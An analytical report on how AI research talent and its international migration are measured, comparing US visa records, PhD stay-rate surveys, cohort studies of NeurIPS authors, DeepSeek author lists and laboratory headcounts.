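A researcher can also work in the United States through several other routes, and no two of them produce the same kind of record.

| Route | What the usual series counts | Are renewals mixed in? | Can AI work be identified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-1B | Petitions filed or approved | Yes, unless limited to initial employment | Roughly, from employer and job title |
| O-1A | Petitions approved, or O-1 visas issued abroad | Yes, in petitions | Rarely |
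| EB-1A | Petitions approved, or green cards granted | No, but a person can file more than once | Rarely |
| National interest waiver | Petitions approved | No, but many people also file for EB-1A | Rarely |
| Work after a student visa | Work authorisations, or students who hold one | Yes, in authorisations | Only from the field of study |

The O-1A is a temporary visa for people of extraordinary ability in science, education, business or athletics. It has no annual cap, so the number of approvals can rise and fall with demand. But an O-1A holder who stays in the same job after the first three years usually has to renew every year, so a long-serving researcher can account for more approvals than a new arrival. The State Department's count of O-1 visas combines scientists with film directors and musicians, and it omits people who switch to O-1A status without leaving the country.

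EB-1A is a green-card category for people with extraordinary ability. EB-2, another green-card category, has a national interest waiver that lets applicants skip the usual job offer if their work would benefit the country. Researchers can petition for themselves under both, so the record need not name an employer. Many file under both at once to improve their chances, so one person can have two approvals. Green-card totals avoid this double counting, but the EB-2 total includes both waiver recipients and people sponsored by employers, and the totals for each broad category include spouses and children.

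*Legal Immigration Still Works*, a review of USCIS data for the middle of fiscal year 2025 by the law firm Maynard Nexsen, found fewer employer-sponsored green-card petitions and fewer approvals. The firm could not tell whether officials had become stricter or were working through a backlog. Either explanation would have little bearing on AI researchers who petition for themselves.

Foreign students can work for a year after graduating under Optional Practical Training (OPT), and graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can extend this to three years. The government's student database is one of the better sources because it identifies each person and their field of study, but it is poor at identifying AI students. The official list of university subjects has included a code for artificial intelligence and robotics since 2016, but Stanford HAI notes that very few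 universities use it. Most classify their AI students under general computer science.

Including related fields greatly increases the total. On Stanford HAI's broad definition, American universities awarded 6,030 doctorates in AI software fields in 2024. A survey of computing departments, which Stanford HAI also uses, found only 442 new AI PhDs entering academia, government or industry in the United States and Canada that year. The first count is nearly fourteen times the second, although both are of doctorates classed as AI.

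### One researcher, thirteen records

Clara, a hypothetical physicist from Brazil, starts a doctorate in Illinois in 2014 and switches to machine learning in her third year. She graduates in 2019 and takes a job at an AI laboratory. Her employer enters her in the H-1B lottery in 2020 and 2021, and she is selected the second time. She moves to a rival company in 2022, visits her parents that Christmas and gets an H-1B visa at the consulate so that she can return. In 2023 she transfers to an office in another city, which requires an amended petition. USCIS extends her stay in early 2025, and she receives a green card later that year.

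| Series | Times it includes Clara | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Student visas issued abroad | 1 | 2014 |
| Authorisations to work after study | 2 | 2019, 2020 |
| H-1B lottery registrations | 2 | 2020, 2021 |
| H-1B petitions approved | 4 | 2021, 2022, 2023, 2025 |
| H-1B visas issued abroad | 1 | 2022 |
| Green-card petitions approved (EB-1A and waiver) | 2 | 2024 |
| Green cards | 1 | 2025 |

Clara moved to the United States once but has 13 entries. Counting only H-1B approvals for initial employment reduces her four approvals to one, but that one dates from 2021, seven years after she arrived. This is common among people with advanced degrees. According to Hoover Institution figures, 78% of approved petitions for holders of a master's degree or higher went to people already in the country as students. Their H-1B approvals record a change of legal status, so counting them as arrivals would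 put the moves in the wrong year. Clara's 2014 student visa has the right date, but she was a physicist then, so it would not identify her as AI talent.

An Indian colleague with the same career would probably have more entries. No country's citizens can receive more than 7% of employment green cards in a year, so Indians wait far longer and have to keep renewing their H-1Bs. In fiscal year 2025 USCIS approved 76,490 petitions for a second or later extension. Comparing nationalities by total approvals would therefore overstate the number of Indian workers relative to Brazilians.

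### People the records miss

Foreign workers who get green cards disappear from the temporary-worker series, even if they keep the same jobs. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2022) report in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* that about 59,000 people who had earned American STEM doctorates as foreign citizens between 2000 and 2007 were living in the United States in February 2017. Only about 3,400 of them, or 6%, still had temporary status. The rest had become permanent residents or citizens, so a count of current visa holders would have missed nearly all of the group.

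American-born researchers never appear in the records, so one who comes home after ten years at a London laboratory adds to the stock without any application. Canadians can often work under a trade agreement by applying at the border, without a visa or a petition to USCIS, so a Canadian researcher who moves from Montreal to New York may not appear under any route in the table.

The most serious omission from visa records is departures. If Clara had resigned in 2024 and moved to Zurich, her earlier approvals would have stayed in the totals, because USCIS counts its first decision on each petition and ignores later revocations. A green-card holder who moves to Beijing may keep the card for some time, and a naturalised citizen needs no permission to leave. Visa records can at best measure arrivals, so an analyst who wants net flow needs another source for departures.

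### What the new fees do to the series

In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visas. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reported that employers had typically paid $2,000 to $5,000 before, and that few had paid the new fee. The fee did not apply to people already in the country on student visas. A federal judge struck it down on 8 June 2026 as a tax that Congress had not authorised, and on 24 July an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. Law360's *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies* describes a separate ruling against the policies that put the fee into effect.

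The president has nevertheless extended the H-1B fee until 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). Anderson noted in *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026) that the courts were still blocking the fee when Trump renewed it.

The fee could sharply reduce arrivals without changing the number of new H-1Bs. Suppose 17,000 of the 85,000 capped places would normally go to people living abroad. If the fee deters all of their employers, graduates of American universities will take the places instead. The H-1B series will still show 85,000 new workers, while arrivals through this route fall from 17,000 to zero. Some employers may also bring people in on O-1A visas to avoid the fee, which would raise the O-1A series without any change in the number of exceptional researchers.

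The official data can't yet show any of this, because fiscal year 2025 ended nine days after the fee took effect. The 2026 figures will combine more than eight months with the fee and nearly four without it.

Two proposals from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would affect the students whom the first fee did not. *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), a draft rule from August, would add $103,265 to every petition subject to the cap. *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), proposed in October, would charge $70,000 for a graduate's first period of work and $30,000 for any later one. De Guzman (2026), in *Trump Administration Proposes $70K Fee for International Students to Work in U.S*, reported that the department calls the training programme a "magnet for fraud". The Institute for Progress's *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) calls the programme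 the country's most important pipeline for global talent. Colleges would have to pay the training fee, and Alonso (2026), in *Colleges Say OPT Fee Would Cost Tens of Millions*, reported that dozens had told the department they could not afford it. In November the training fee was still a proposal.

The work fee would probably affect AI researchers more than the 2025 H-1B fee did, since most H-1B workers with advanced degrees come through American universities. The statistics would be confusing at first, because students who expected the fee would hurry to start work before it began, making authorisations jump and then slump. After that, the fall in authorisations would overstate the loss of people, because some graduates would leave the country but others would take university jobs with cap-exempt H-1Bs.

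Student records may change too. Law360's *Trump Admin Seeks Revival Of Blocked Fixed-Term Visa Rule* reports that the government is asking a Massachusetts court to revive a rule that would set firm time limits on student visas. Doctoral students whose research ran past the limit would presumably have to apply for more time, and each application would add a record.

### Britain, France and China

Britain's Global Talent visa is for leaders and promising people in research, digital technology and the arts. Applicants usually need an endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society, but not a job offer. Its holders are therefore closer than H-1B holders to a list of exceptional people, although they include people outside AI, such as novelists and historians. The Home Office counts main applicants separately from their families, and visas issued abroad separately from permissions granted inside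 the country, so an analyst can avoid counting spouses as researchers or renewals as arrivals. This is harder with the American data. But the visa isn't tied to an employer, so the statistics don't show how many holders work at Google DeepMind.

France's long-term talent visas fell by 7.9% in 2025, according to provisional figures that Pal and colleagues cite. Visas for salaried workers fell by 15.9%, while those in the *compétences et talents* category, which includes scientists, rose by 1.4%. The second category probably contains more researchers. In their introduction, Pal and colleagues describe a sharp decline for "salaried tech workers", but they give the figure for salaried workers in general, "including in tech". A fall of 15.9% across all industries could be compatible with almost any change in AI. EU citizens do not need these visas, so the figures would also miss a German engineer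 who joined a French laboratory.

China introduced its K visa on 1 October 2025 for young foreigners with science and technology qualifications, who do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. The government doesn't appear to publish regular figures for it. Even complete figures would leave out Chinese citizens returning from abroad, the movement that most concerns forecasters, because they need no visa. Returnees who had become American citizens would need one, since China does not recognise dual nationality, but many would be too old for a visa aimed at recent graduates. The number of K visas could therefore rise whether more or fewer researchers were returning.

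### Stated plans and later residence

Visa records miss departures, so American estimates of who stays rely on surveys of people with doctorates. The Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual census of new PhD graduates from American universities run for the National Science Foundation (NSF), includes a question about whether they plan to stay in the country. *Trends in U.S. Intention-to-Stay Rates of International Ph.D. Graduates* (Zwetsloot, Feldgoise and Dunham, 2020) found little evidence in the answers that the United States was becoming less attractive, either to international students as a whole or to Chinese students.

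Earlier studies found a strong correlation between graduates' plans to stay and actual stay rates, which supports using plans to compare groups, such as Chinese and Canadian graduates. Plans are less reliable when visa rules change suddenly, since a graduate can sincerely plan to stay in May and lose the visa lottery the following spring.

The Survey of Doctorate Recipients, which the NSF runs every two years, records where a sample of people with American research doctorates in science, engineering or health live. The Cato Institute notes that the survey has included graduates living abroad only since 2010, and that analysts can link its records to the plans the same people stated at graduation. Analysts can therefore check whether individuals did what they had planned.

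Corrigan and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), used the 2017 edition of the NSF's survey of doctorate recipients. The NSF sampled 124,580 people who earned doctorates before July 2015 and asked about their immigration status in early February 2017. Of more than 178,000 foreign citizens who had earned STEM doctorates between 2000 and 2015, about 77% still lived in the United States. The rate was 90% for Chinese citizens, 87% for Indians and 66% for other foreign citizens. Among graduates in computer science and mathematics, the closest field to AI in the study, the rate was 76%, so there is no sign that they were unusually likely to leave.

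The researchers first used the 2019 survey, but switched editions after the NSF warned that graduates living abroad had been less likely to respond. If 770 of 1,000 graduates stay and 230 leave, and 70% of those who stayed and 50% of those who left respond, the survey will count 539 people who stayed and 115 who left, giving a stay rate of 82% instead of 77%. Statisticians can correct for this if they know who failed to respond and where they live, but people who have moved abroad are the hardest to trace. The overall rate was 77% in both editions, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't rule out the errors for individual countries that the NSF had warned about.

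### The nine in ten who stayed

People often confuse two claims about Chinese graduates. The first is Corrigan and colleagues' estimate that about 50,000 of 55,000 Chinese STEM graduates from 2000 to 2015 were living in the United States in early 2017. The second covers only AI. The New York Times, in a passage that CSET reproduces on its website, credits CSET with finding that, through 2018, nine out of ten Chinese citizens who completed AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years. If the observations ended in 2018, only people who had graduated by 2013 could have been followed for five years.

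The 90% average also hides differences between cohorts. The table gives the share of each group living in the United States in February 2017.

| Year of doctorate | Chinese citizens | Citizens of countries other than China and India |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–01 | 96% | 64% |
| 2002–03 | 91% | 54% |
| 2004–05 | 94% | 61% |
| 2006–07 | 90% | 60% |
| 2008–09 | 89% | 70% |
| 2010–11 | 85% | 65% |
| 2012–13 | 86% | 71% |
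| 2014–15 | 94% | 76% |

In the right-hand column, older cohorts generally have lower stay rates, as expected if people leave gradually. The Chinese column shows the opposite for most of the period. Only 4% of the 2000–01 graduates had left after some 16 years, compared with about 15% of the 2010–13 graduates after a much shorter time. Corrigan and colleagues observe that most Chinese graduates who leave do so immediately, so the lower stay rates of later cohorts probably reflect different decisions by those graduates. Sampling error may explain some of the difference, because each figure comes from a small part of the survey.

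The rebound to 94% for 2014–15 is weaker evidence than it looks. In February 2017, 72% of that group still had temporary status, and many could have been working on the authorisation that came with their student visa, without yet having had to win the lottery or find another route. The 94% figure also counts anyone who left in 2018 as having stayed.

PhD graduates are also only part of the supply. O'Brien, of the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, estimates that about three-quarters of foreign PhD graduates stay long-term, compared with half of master's graduates and fewer than one in five bachelor's graduates. Stanford HAI's figures imply that in 2024 about 63,600 foreign students earned master's degrees in AI software fields and about 3,300 earned doctorates. If O'Brien's rates held for those fields, about 31,800 master's graduates and 2,500 PhD graduates would stay. Most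 would never work on frontier AI, but the laboratories do hire engineers without doctorates, and the nine-in-ten figure does not apply to them.

### Why old stay rates say little about new arrivals

A stay rate is a share of the people who came, so it can remain constant while the number of people collapses. For one entering class of doctoral students:

number who stay = number who enter × share who graduate × stay rate

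If 2,000 students enter, 80% graduate and 90% of the graduates stay, the country gains 1,440 researchers. If only 1,000 enter the following year and nothing else changes, it gains 720, even though the stay rate is still 90%.

New arrivals may also differ from their predecessors. Most people who graduated between 2000 and 2015 chose an American university between the mid-1990s and about 2010, when China had far fewer well-paid AI jobs and nobody had proposed a $70,000 fee on their first job. Corrigan and colleagues note that graduates are more likely to stay when immigration restrictions are lighter and prospects at home are poorer, and both conditions have since changed. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers from the 2019 NeurIPS sample, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, but they too had begun their careers before these changes.

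FWD.us' *Advanced International STEM Students Increasingly Anticipate Shorter-Term Work Stays After Graduation* reports a survey in which more of the people considering advanced STEM degrees in the United States now plan to stay only for a short time afterwards. This is weak evidence, because FWD.us, which commissioned the survey, campaigns for easier immigration, and the respondents had not yet enrolled. But the survey covers people who have yet to arrive, whom the CSET studies could not include.

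Students who began a doctorate in autumn 2026 will probably graduate in 2031 or 2032, so nobody can calculate their five-year stay rate until about 2037. But the government's student database records new enrolments by nationality, degree level and field, and could show within months whether fewer foreigners had started doctorates in computer science.

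## Studies that follow named researchers and laboratory staff

The stay rates of today's students will not be known for a decade, but analysts can already find out what became of researchers who were in the United States years ago. They list a group of researchers at one date, record where each person works, and look everyone up again later. Epidemiologists call such a group a cohort. Because the list is fixed, newcomers can't change the denominator, and people who stop publishing stay on it. Looking people up by hand is slow, which keeps the lists short.

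### The 100 researchers of 2019

Sheehan and Zhuang followed 100 Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors from 2019 and found that 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Of the other 13, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities and three were at institutions in other countries. Because the study traced all 100 people, it avoids the guesswork about missing people that the NSF's survey of doctorate recipients requires.

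The 100 represent a larger group, all the Chinese-trained authors at US institutions in 2019, so the true share may not be exactly 87%. The margin formula used for the conference shares gives 80% to 94%, but it works poorly for small samples when a share is close to 100%. Wilson's interval is more reliable:

interval = (*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With 87 of the 100 people remaining after six years, the 95% confidence interval for the share remaining is 79% to 92%. If the same fraction *r* of the group left each year, then (1 − *r*)⁶ = 0.87, so *r* is about 2.3% a year, and the ends of the interval give 1.3% and 3.9%. The rate for moves to China alone is 1.7% a year.

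Sheehan and Zhuang compared their result with a historical stay rate of around 90% for Chinese researchers who came for PhDs, and found it perhaps surprising that tensions between the two countries had not lowered the rate further. A sample of 100 can't show whether the rate fell at all, because 90% is within the result's margin of error. Narrowing that margin to three points would require a sample of about 480.

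The exit rate was probably not constant either. Most Chinese PhD graduates who leave do so immediately, and some of the 100 were students in 2019. By 2025 only six of those who stayed were still doctoral students or postdocs, while 40 were professors and 41 worked for companies, so most had passed the point at which people tend to leave. A list of students about to graduate would probably show more departures. In Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a doctoral student in Texas estimates that 30% of the AI researchers around them return to China. That is well above Sheehan and Zhuang's 10%, but one student's acquaintances are not a random sample, and they are deciding whether to stay under stricter visa policies.

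Because the 2.3% comes from comparing two dates, it also leaves out anyone who left and returned between them. Someone who moved to Beijing in 2020 and came back in 2024 counts as having stayed.

The classification is based on the employer, so a researcher who transferred to Microsoft's Beijing laboratory would be among the 87. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has an office in San Jose, according to Nikkei Asia, and a researcher who joined that office would be among the ten. Sheehan and Zhuang do not say whether they found any such cases.

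### People who never came

A list of people who were in the United States in 2019 leaves out anyone who chose not to go there. Of every 100 NeurIPS 2019 authors with a Chinese first degree, 56 were at US institutions and 37 at Chinese ones. If a tenth of the 56 had since moved to China, the Chinese total would be about 43. Even if all seven who were elsewhere had also moved there, it would be 50. But The Economist found that 68% of Chinese-trained authors at NeurIPS 2025 were in China. New authors must account for most of the increase, and many of them probably never left China.

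Sheehan and Zhuang recognise this, and warn that the United States may be losing its ability to attract the next generation. They are concerned about the proportion of Chinese-trained researchers who come, but the combined conference figures suggest that the number at US institutions has risen.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US institutions' share of authors | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Chinese-trained share of authors at US institutions | 27% | 38% | 35% |
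| Chinese-trained authors at US institutions, as a share of all authors | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| Accepted papers | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Estimated number of Chinese-trained authors at US institutions (2019 = 1) | 1 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The last row assumes that the number of different authors per paper stayed the same. It describes a stock that includes many people who arrived years earlier, so it could keep growing for a while after arrivals fell.

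A study can detect people who never came to the United States only if its list starts before they decide where to go. An analyst could take everyone who earned a first degree in computer science at Tsinghua University in 2020, then record who went abroad, who came back and who never left. It would also help to follow the roughly 70 Chinese-trained authors in the 2019 sample who were at Chinese institutions, because some may have since moved to the United States. Without them, the Carnegie follow-up measures only departures and can't be used to calculate net flow.

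### DeepSeek's authors

Researchers can also start from a laboratory and trace the past careers of its staff. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, listed 223 people credited on the first five papers from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. They took each person's past affiliations from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research papers. The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026, adding two more papers.

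| | 2025 study | 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

The share of authors with known affiliations fell from 90% to 76%, leaving 85 of the 356 unaccounted for. Among the other 271, 53.5% had only ever worked or studied in China. Depending on the histories of the 85, the share for all 356 could be from 41% to 65%. The ten authors without affiliations in the 2025 study had published very little, which suggests they were junior staff. If the 85 are similar, most of them probably trained in China, and 53.5% is too low.

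The affiliations also contain errors. OpenAlex takes them from papers, so a DeepSeek engineer who took a master's degree in New York without publishing anything there would appear never to have left China. It can also merge people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston's list of US affiliations includes Pfizer, Amgen, a cancer centre and a fuel-cell company, and shows a few authors as still at places like Boston Children's Hospital. So many such cases suggest merged namesakes, even if a language-model engineer could once have worked at a drug company. Zegart and Johnston also place Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, among those who moved repeatedly between China and the United States, although accounts of his career usually describe him as a Zhejiang University graduate who built his companies in Hangzhou.

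The productivity figures raise the same suspicion, because the median DeepSeek author in the 2025 study had published 24 works, a high number for a pool that includes data annotators and compliance staff.

Even careful readers could confuse two researchers named Yao Shunyu, whose names are spelled the same in the Latin alphabet but differ in Chinese characters. Nikkei Asia reports that one left OpenAI to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. Metz and Tan's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* reports that the other left Anthropic for Google. Only the first moved from an American company to a Chinese one.

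Merging the records of people with the same name can only add countries to a person's history, so it makes DeepSeek's staff look more international than they are. If the foreign histories of all 15 authors with a current US affiliation in the 2025 study came from such mergers, the share of authors with purely Chinese careers would rise from 55% to 63%.

The figures for DeepSeek's most regular authors suggest that OpenAlex's records are unstable. Zegart and Johnston found 31 people credited on all five papers, and the update found 31 credited on all seven. Anyone credited on all seven must also have been credited on the first five, so these should be the same people, unless the researchers changed how they matched names. In 2025, 14 of the 28 with known affiliations had only Chinese ones, compared with ten of 31 a year later. At least four people must therefore have gained a foreign affiliation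 in the data while still writing papers for DeepSeek. A few may have taken posts abroad, but it seems more likely that OpenAlex revised its records.

### Starting from people who ended up in China

According to the Hoover Institution, 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile contributors ended up in China. The equivalent share in the 2025 study was about 67%. Of the 171 authors at Chinese institutions, 111 had never left China, and the other 60 were among the 90 authors who had been elsewhere. Both editions present this as evidence that American institutions train researchers who then leave.

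DeepSeek's author list consists of people who contributed to a Chinese company's models, so most of them are likely to be in China. Suppose 10,000 Chinese researchers work in the United States and 1,000 return, of whom DeepSeek hires 70. It also credits ten who stayed abroad, perhaps former interns. A study of DeepSeek's authors would find that 70 of 80 mobile researchers, or 88%, had ended up in China, while a study that started with the 10,000 would find that 10% had. Both figures would be correct, but only the second measures how likely a Chinese researcher in the United States is to leave. A study of OpenAI's Chinese-trained staff would find nearly all of them still in the United States.

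Nearly 30% of the mobile contributors were recorded outside China. Some had presumably left DeepSeek, and others may be different people with the same names. The 70.3% recorded in China probably reflects staff turnover and matching errors as much as migration.

The update also reports that longer stays in the United States did not make people more likely to remain there. Only 13 people had spent five or more years in the country, too few to reveal anything but a very strong effect. In the 2025 study, three of the nine long-stayers were still at US institutions, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 65%. Of the 49 authors with any US affiliation, 31 had one for only one year. That could mean a visiting studentship or one co-authored paper, so the data do not support describing all of them as trained in the United States.

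The claim that holds up best is that DeepSeek built models close to the world's best even though more than half of its authors with known histories appear never to have worked or studied abroad. Because this claim is about who works at one laboratory, starting from that laboratory's authors does not weaken it. Correcting for namesakes would strengthen it.

### What an author list counts

Even a perfectly matched list depends on whom a company chooses to credit. DeepSeek's V3 report credits 148 people for research and engineering, 30 for data annotation, 17 for business and compliance, and two for a mixture of these. DeepSeek's first paper had 86 authors and separately named 53 non-authors from the annotation, business, compliance and design teams. Forty of those 53 became authors on later papers, so the author count rose partly because DeepSeek changed whom it listed as authors.

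Zegart and Johnston counted technical and non-technical staff together, which affects their main result because a company is likely to hire its annotators and compliance staff locally. In the extreme case, if the 47 non-technical people on the V3 report were all among the 201 authors with known affiliations and had never left China, removing them would leave 64 of 154 technical staff, or 42%, with purely Chinese careers.

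Where companies distinguish between levels of contribution, counting only core contributors gives a much smaller number. DeepSeek's report on R1, a reasoning model, names 194 people, of whom 18 are "core contributors". Nine people appear in either the report's author list or the preprint server's, but not both. DeepSeek's reports also list former staff, marked with an asterisk.

Practices differ even more between companies. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models lists more than 3,000 people, about 15 times as many as DeepSeek's V3 report, because Google has more researchers and credits people across a much larger organisation. Anthropic has usually published the system cards that describe its models without naming individual authors, so a count of credited contributors would be zero. When Meta announced its Superintelligence Lab, Mark Zuckerberg named 11 researchers. Metz and Tan report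 that all 11 were immigrants and seven were born in China, but these were the hires Meta most wanted to advertise, and their origins may not be typical of the laboratory.

Citation counts have the same problem. Zegart and Johnston compared DeepSeek's authors with the 265 people on the system card for OpenAI's o1 model, and argued that many central DeepSeek contributors were more academically established. Their best evidence is that DeepSeek's 31 regular authors had a median of 501 citations, against 338 for the OpenAI list. But appearing on five papers selects for long-serving technical staff, and the OpenAI list has no comparable filter. Comparing all DeepSeek authors with the full OpenAI list reverses the result, with medians of 249 for DeepSeek and 338 for OpenAI. DeepSeek's median later rose to 681, partly because its own papers were popular. If a report with 194 authors receives 500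 citations, each author gains 500, including an annotator with no other papers.

An author list is most useful when it separates technical roles and the analyst compares people in the same role. It can then show where a laboratory's engineers trained, but not whether one company has more engineers than another.

### Laboratory headcounts

Company filings count employees, so the question of credit doesn't arise. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) took its headcount from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. The Information reported in 2023 that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees at the start of that year to 300, and OpenAI from 375 in February to 770.

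| Date | Anthropic employees |
|---|---|
| Start of 2023 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | about 940 |
| 30 September 2026 | about 5,300 |

From the end of 2024 to September 2026, Anthropic's workforce doubled roughly every eight months. Its frontier AI talent would have grown at the same pace only if the mix of jobs stayed the same, which is unlikely because its sales rose fourteenfold in a year. American disclosure rules require companies to report their number of employees where it matters to investors, but not the share who do technical work. If between a third and two-thirds of Anthropic's staff were technical, it would have about 1,800 to 3,500 technical employees.

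Job titles would not settle who counts as frontier AI talent. According to Stocktwits' *Anthropic To Triple International Staff, Expand Applied AI Team Fivefold*, which relays a CNBC report, Anthropic planned to expand its applied AI team fivefold. People in such teams typically help customers use existing models. Many are engineers, and some could probably help build the next model, but hiring 100 of them adds less capacity to train frontier systems than the headcount suggests.

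A company's total headcount is a poor guide to a country's stock of talent. Under the same plan, Anthropic intended to triple its workforce outside the United States, and its chief commercial officer said that until recently it had not had a significant presence in Europe or Japan. Counting staff by the location of their company's headquarters would assign all of the new staff abroad to the United States.

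A lab's headcount can also grow without the national stock growing. Anthropic added about 4,360 people in 21 months, or 208 a month. In Zeki's data, the whole United States had a net gain of 26 AI authors and inventors a month in 2025. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap suggests that most of Anthropic's hires either already lived in the country or fell outside Zeki's definition.

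Epoch AI compiles staff totals for the leading developers from company statements and press reports. These totals make companies easier to compare, but they have to combine figures from different dates, and a company that gives its number of "researchers" in one interview and "employees" in another can appear to have doubled in size. Privately owned laboratories such as DeepSeek do not have to publish a headcount. It would be more useful than any existing total if each laboratory published a yearly table of its technical staff by country of work.

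### The departure that an average hides

Yang Zhilin was one of the ten people in the Carnegie follow-up who left for Chinese institutions. He earned his first degree at Tsinghua and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he was lead author on widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in China. The company has raised more than a billion dollars, and its Kimi models are among the strongest open-weight models. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models. The 87% stay rate gives Yang's departure the same weight as that of someone who left for a low-profile teaching post.

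Suppose a country has 100 researchers, 99 of whom contribute one unit each to frontier AI while one contributes 50, for a total of 149. Ten of them leave. If the exceptional researcher is among them, the country loses 59 units, or 40% of the total. Otherwise it loses ten units, or 7%. If departures are random, the exceptional researcher leaves in one case out of ten, so the average loss is 0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 7%, or about 10%. A headcount also gives a loss of 10%, which is right on average, but the actual loss is always either 7% or 40%.

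A small sample can easily miss a researcher as influential as Yang. If one researcher in 1,000 had that much influence, a random sample of 100 would include one only about 10% of the time. The other 90% of such studies would report a stay rate with no sign that such researchers existed. Sheehan and Zhuang may have been lucky that their sample included Yang.

Departures may not be random either. Two of the ten who went to Chinese institutions founded start-ups, compared with three of the 87 who stayed. If founding a company were unrelated to leaving, at least two of the five founders would be among the ten about 8% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but far from conclusive. Two more of the ten took leadership roles at large technology companies, and five became professors at leading Chinese universities. Someone who can lead a laboratory may have more to gain from returning than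 someone who would join one as an ordinary engineer.

One weakness of the argument that a few people matter far more than the average is that analysts can tell how much each person mattered only afterwards. In 2019 Yang was one of many promising authors, and analysts single him out now because Moonshot succeeded. It is also unclear how much of that success depended on him. If he had stayed in America, another founder might have raised the money and hired many of the same engineers, and DeepSeek's mostly China-trained staff shows that such engineers were available. His importance is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without him, which cannot be measured from a list of names.

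Analysts could partly avoid hindsight by choosing the influential group in advance, for example the core contributors to each leading model, and reporting its stay rate separately. For R1 that group has 18 members, so one departure would lower the rate by more than five percentage points.

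## Where the methods agree, and whether they can be combined

Each way of counting AI talent has its own typical errors, so a finding deserves more trust if it appears in several sources whose errors have different causes.

| Source | What it counts | View of China | Delay | Largest bias | Direction of that bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career profiles (LinkedIn, Revelio Labs) | People whose skills or job titles look like AI work | Almost none | Months or years, until people edit their profiles | Depends on who joins and which skills they list | Broad workforce too high; staff of secretive laboratories too low |
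| Authors and inventors (Zeki) | People who have contributed to an AI paper, dataset or model | None | Longest for newcomers, who must publish first | Misses recent moves by people who have yet to publish | Latest net flow into popular countries probably too low |
| Conference authors (NeurIPS, ICLR) | People on accepted papers | Good | About half a year from submission to conference | Misses laboratories that publish little | US share too low relative to China's |
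| Visa records | Applications and approvals | Only Chinese citizens who go abroad | Up to several years after arrival | Repeat approvals, and no departures | Arrivals too high |
| Surveys of PhD graduates | Foreign graduates still in the country | Only graduates of foreign universities | Several years | People who left are less likely to respond | Stay rate too high |
| Lists of named people | Where each person works later | Depends on the list | Little for the people traced, but the list ages | Depends on where the list starts | A list of past arrivals misses people who never came; a list of one laboratory's staff overstates moves to its country |

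### Findings that survive a change of method

The United States has the largest stock of AI talent outside China in every source that allows the comparison. In Zeki's data, it has 4.4 times as many authors and inventors as India, the next country. At NeurIPS 2025, US institutions had 32% of authors and Chinese institutions had 37%. That leaves 31% for all other countries combined, so none of them can have had more than the United States.

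The American lead is least certain in the broadest count, where Pal and colleagues find that India's AI workforce is only a little smaller than America's. If Indian AI workers are slightly less likely than American ones to have a public profile, India may already have the larger workforce by that definition.

The lead grows when the measure is stricter. Stanford HAI reports that 42.0% of Zeki's authors and inventors in the United States have a PhD, compared with 51.1% in the United Kingdom, 25.8% in Germany and 18.5% in India. The right-hand column below shows the stocks multiplied by these shares.

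| Country | All authors and inventors | Those with a PhD |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | about 92,600 |
| India | 50,460 | about 9,300 |
| Germany | 48,520 | about 12,500 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | about 17,600 |

The United States has about ten times as many PhD holders as India on this count. The right-hand column isn't a count of frontier talent, because many engineers at frontier laboratories have no doctorate, but it suggests that the American lead is not just an effect of counting ordinary software workers.

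The order of the other three countries depends on the definition. India and Germany are almost level among all authors and inventors, while Britain leads both among those with PhDs. That order is uncertain, because the index puts 24% of Germans and 14% of Britons in an "other" education category that may include some doctorates. In the profile data, India is far ahead of Germany. Pal and colleagues report more than 207,000 AI professionals in Bengaluru alone and about 117,000 in all of Germany.

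The ranking of the United States and China also changes with the measure. China had more lead authors at NeurIPS 2025, but American institutions had the larger share of the most selective papers at ICLR 2026. Patents and citations do not settle the ranking either. According to Stanford HAI, the United States has 12.1% of AI patents but receives 51.9% of patent citations, compared with 29.8% for China. However, inventors everywhere tend to cite patents from their own country, and China leads in citations to AI papers. Patents and citations also measure output rather than people.

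The best-supported finding about migration is that most Chinese researchers who were already in the United States stayed there. The National Science Foundation's survey of PhD graduates gives a stay rate of about 90%, and Sheehan and Zhuang found 87 of their 100 conference authors still at US institutions six years later. One is a government survey and the other a search by hand, so the same error is unlikely to affect both. Both cover only people who had arrived by 2019.

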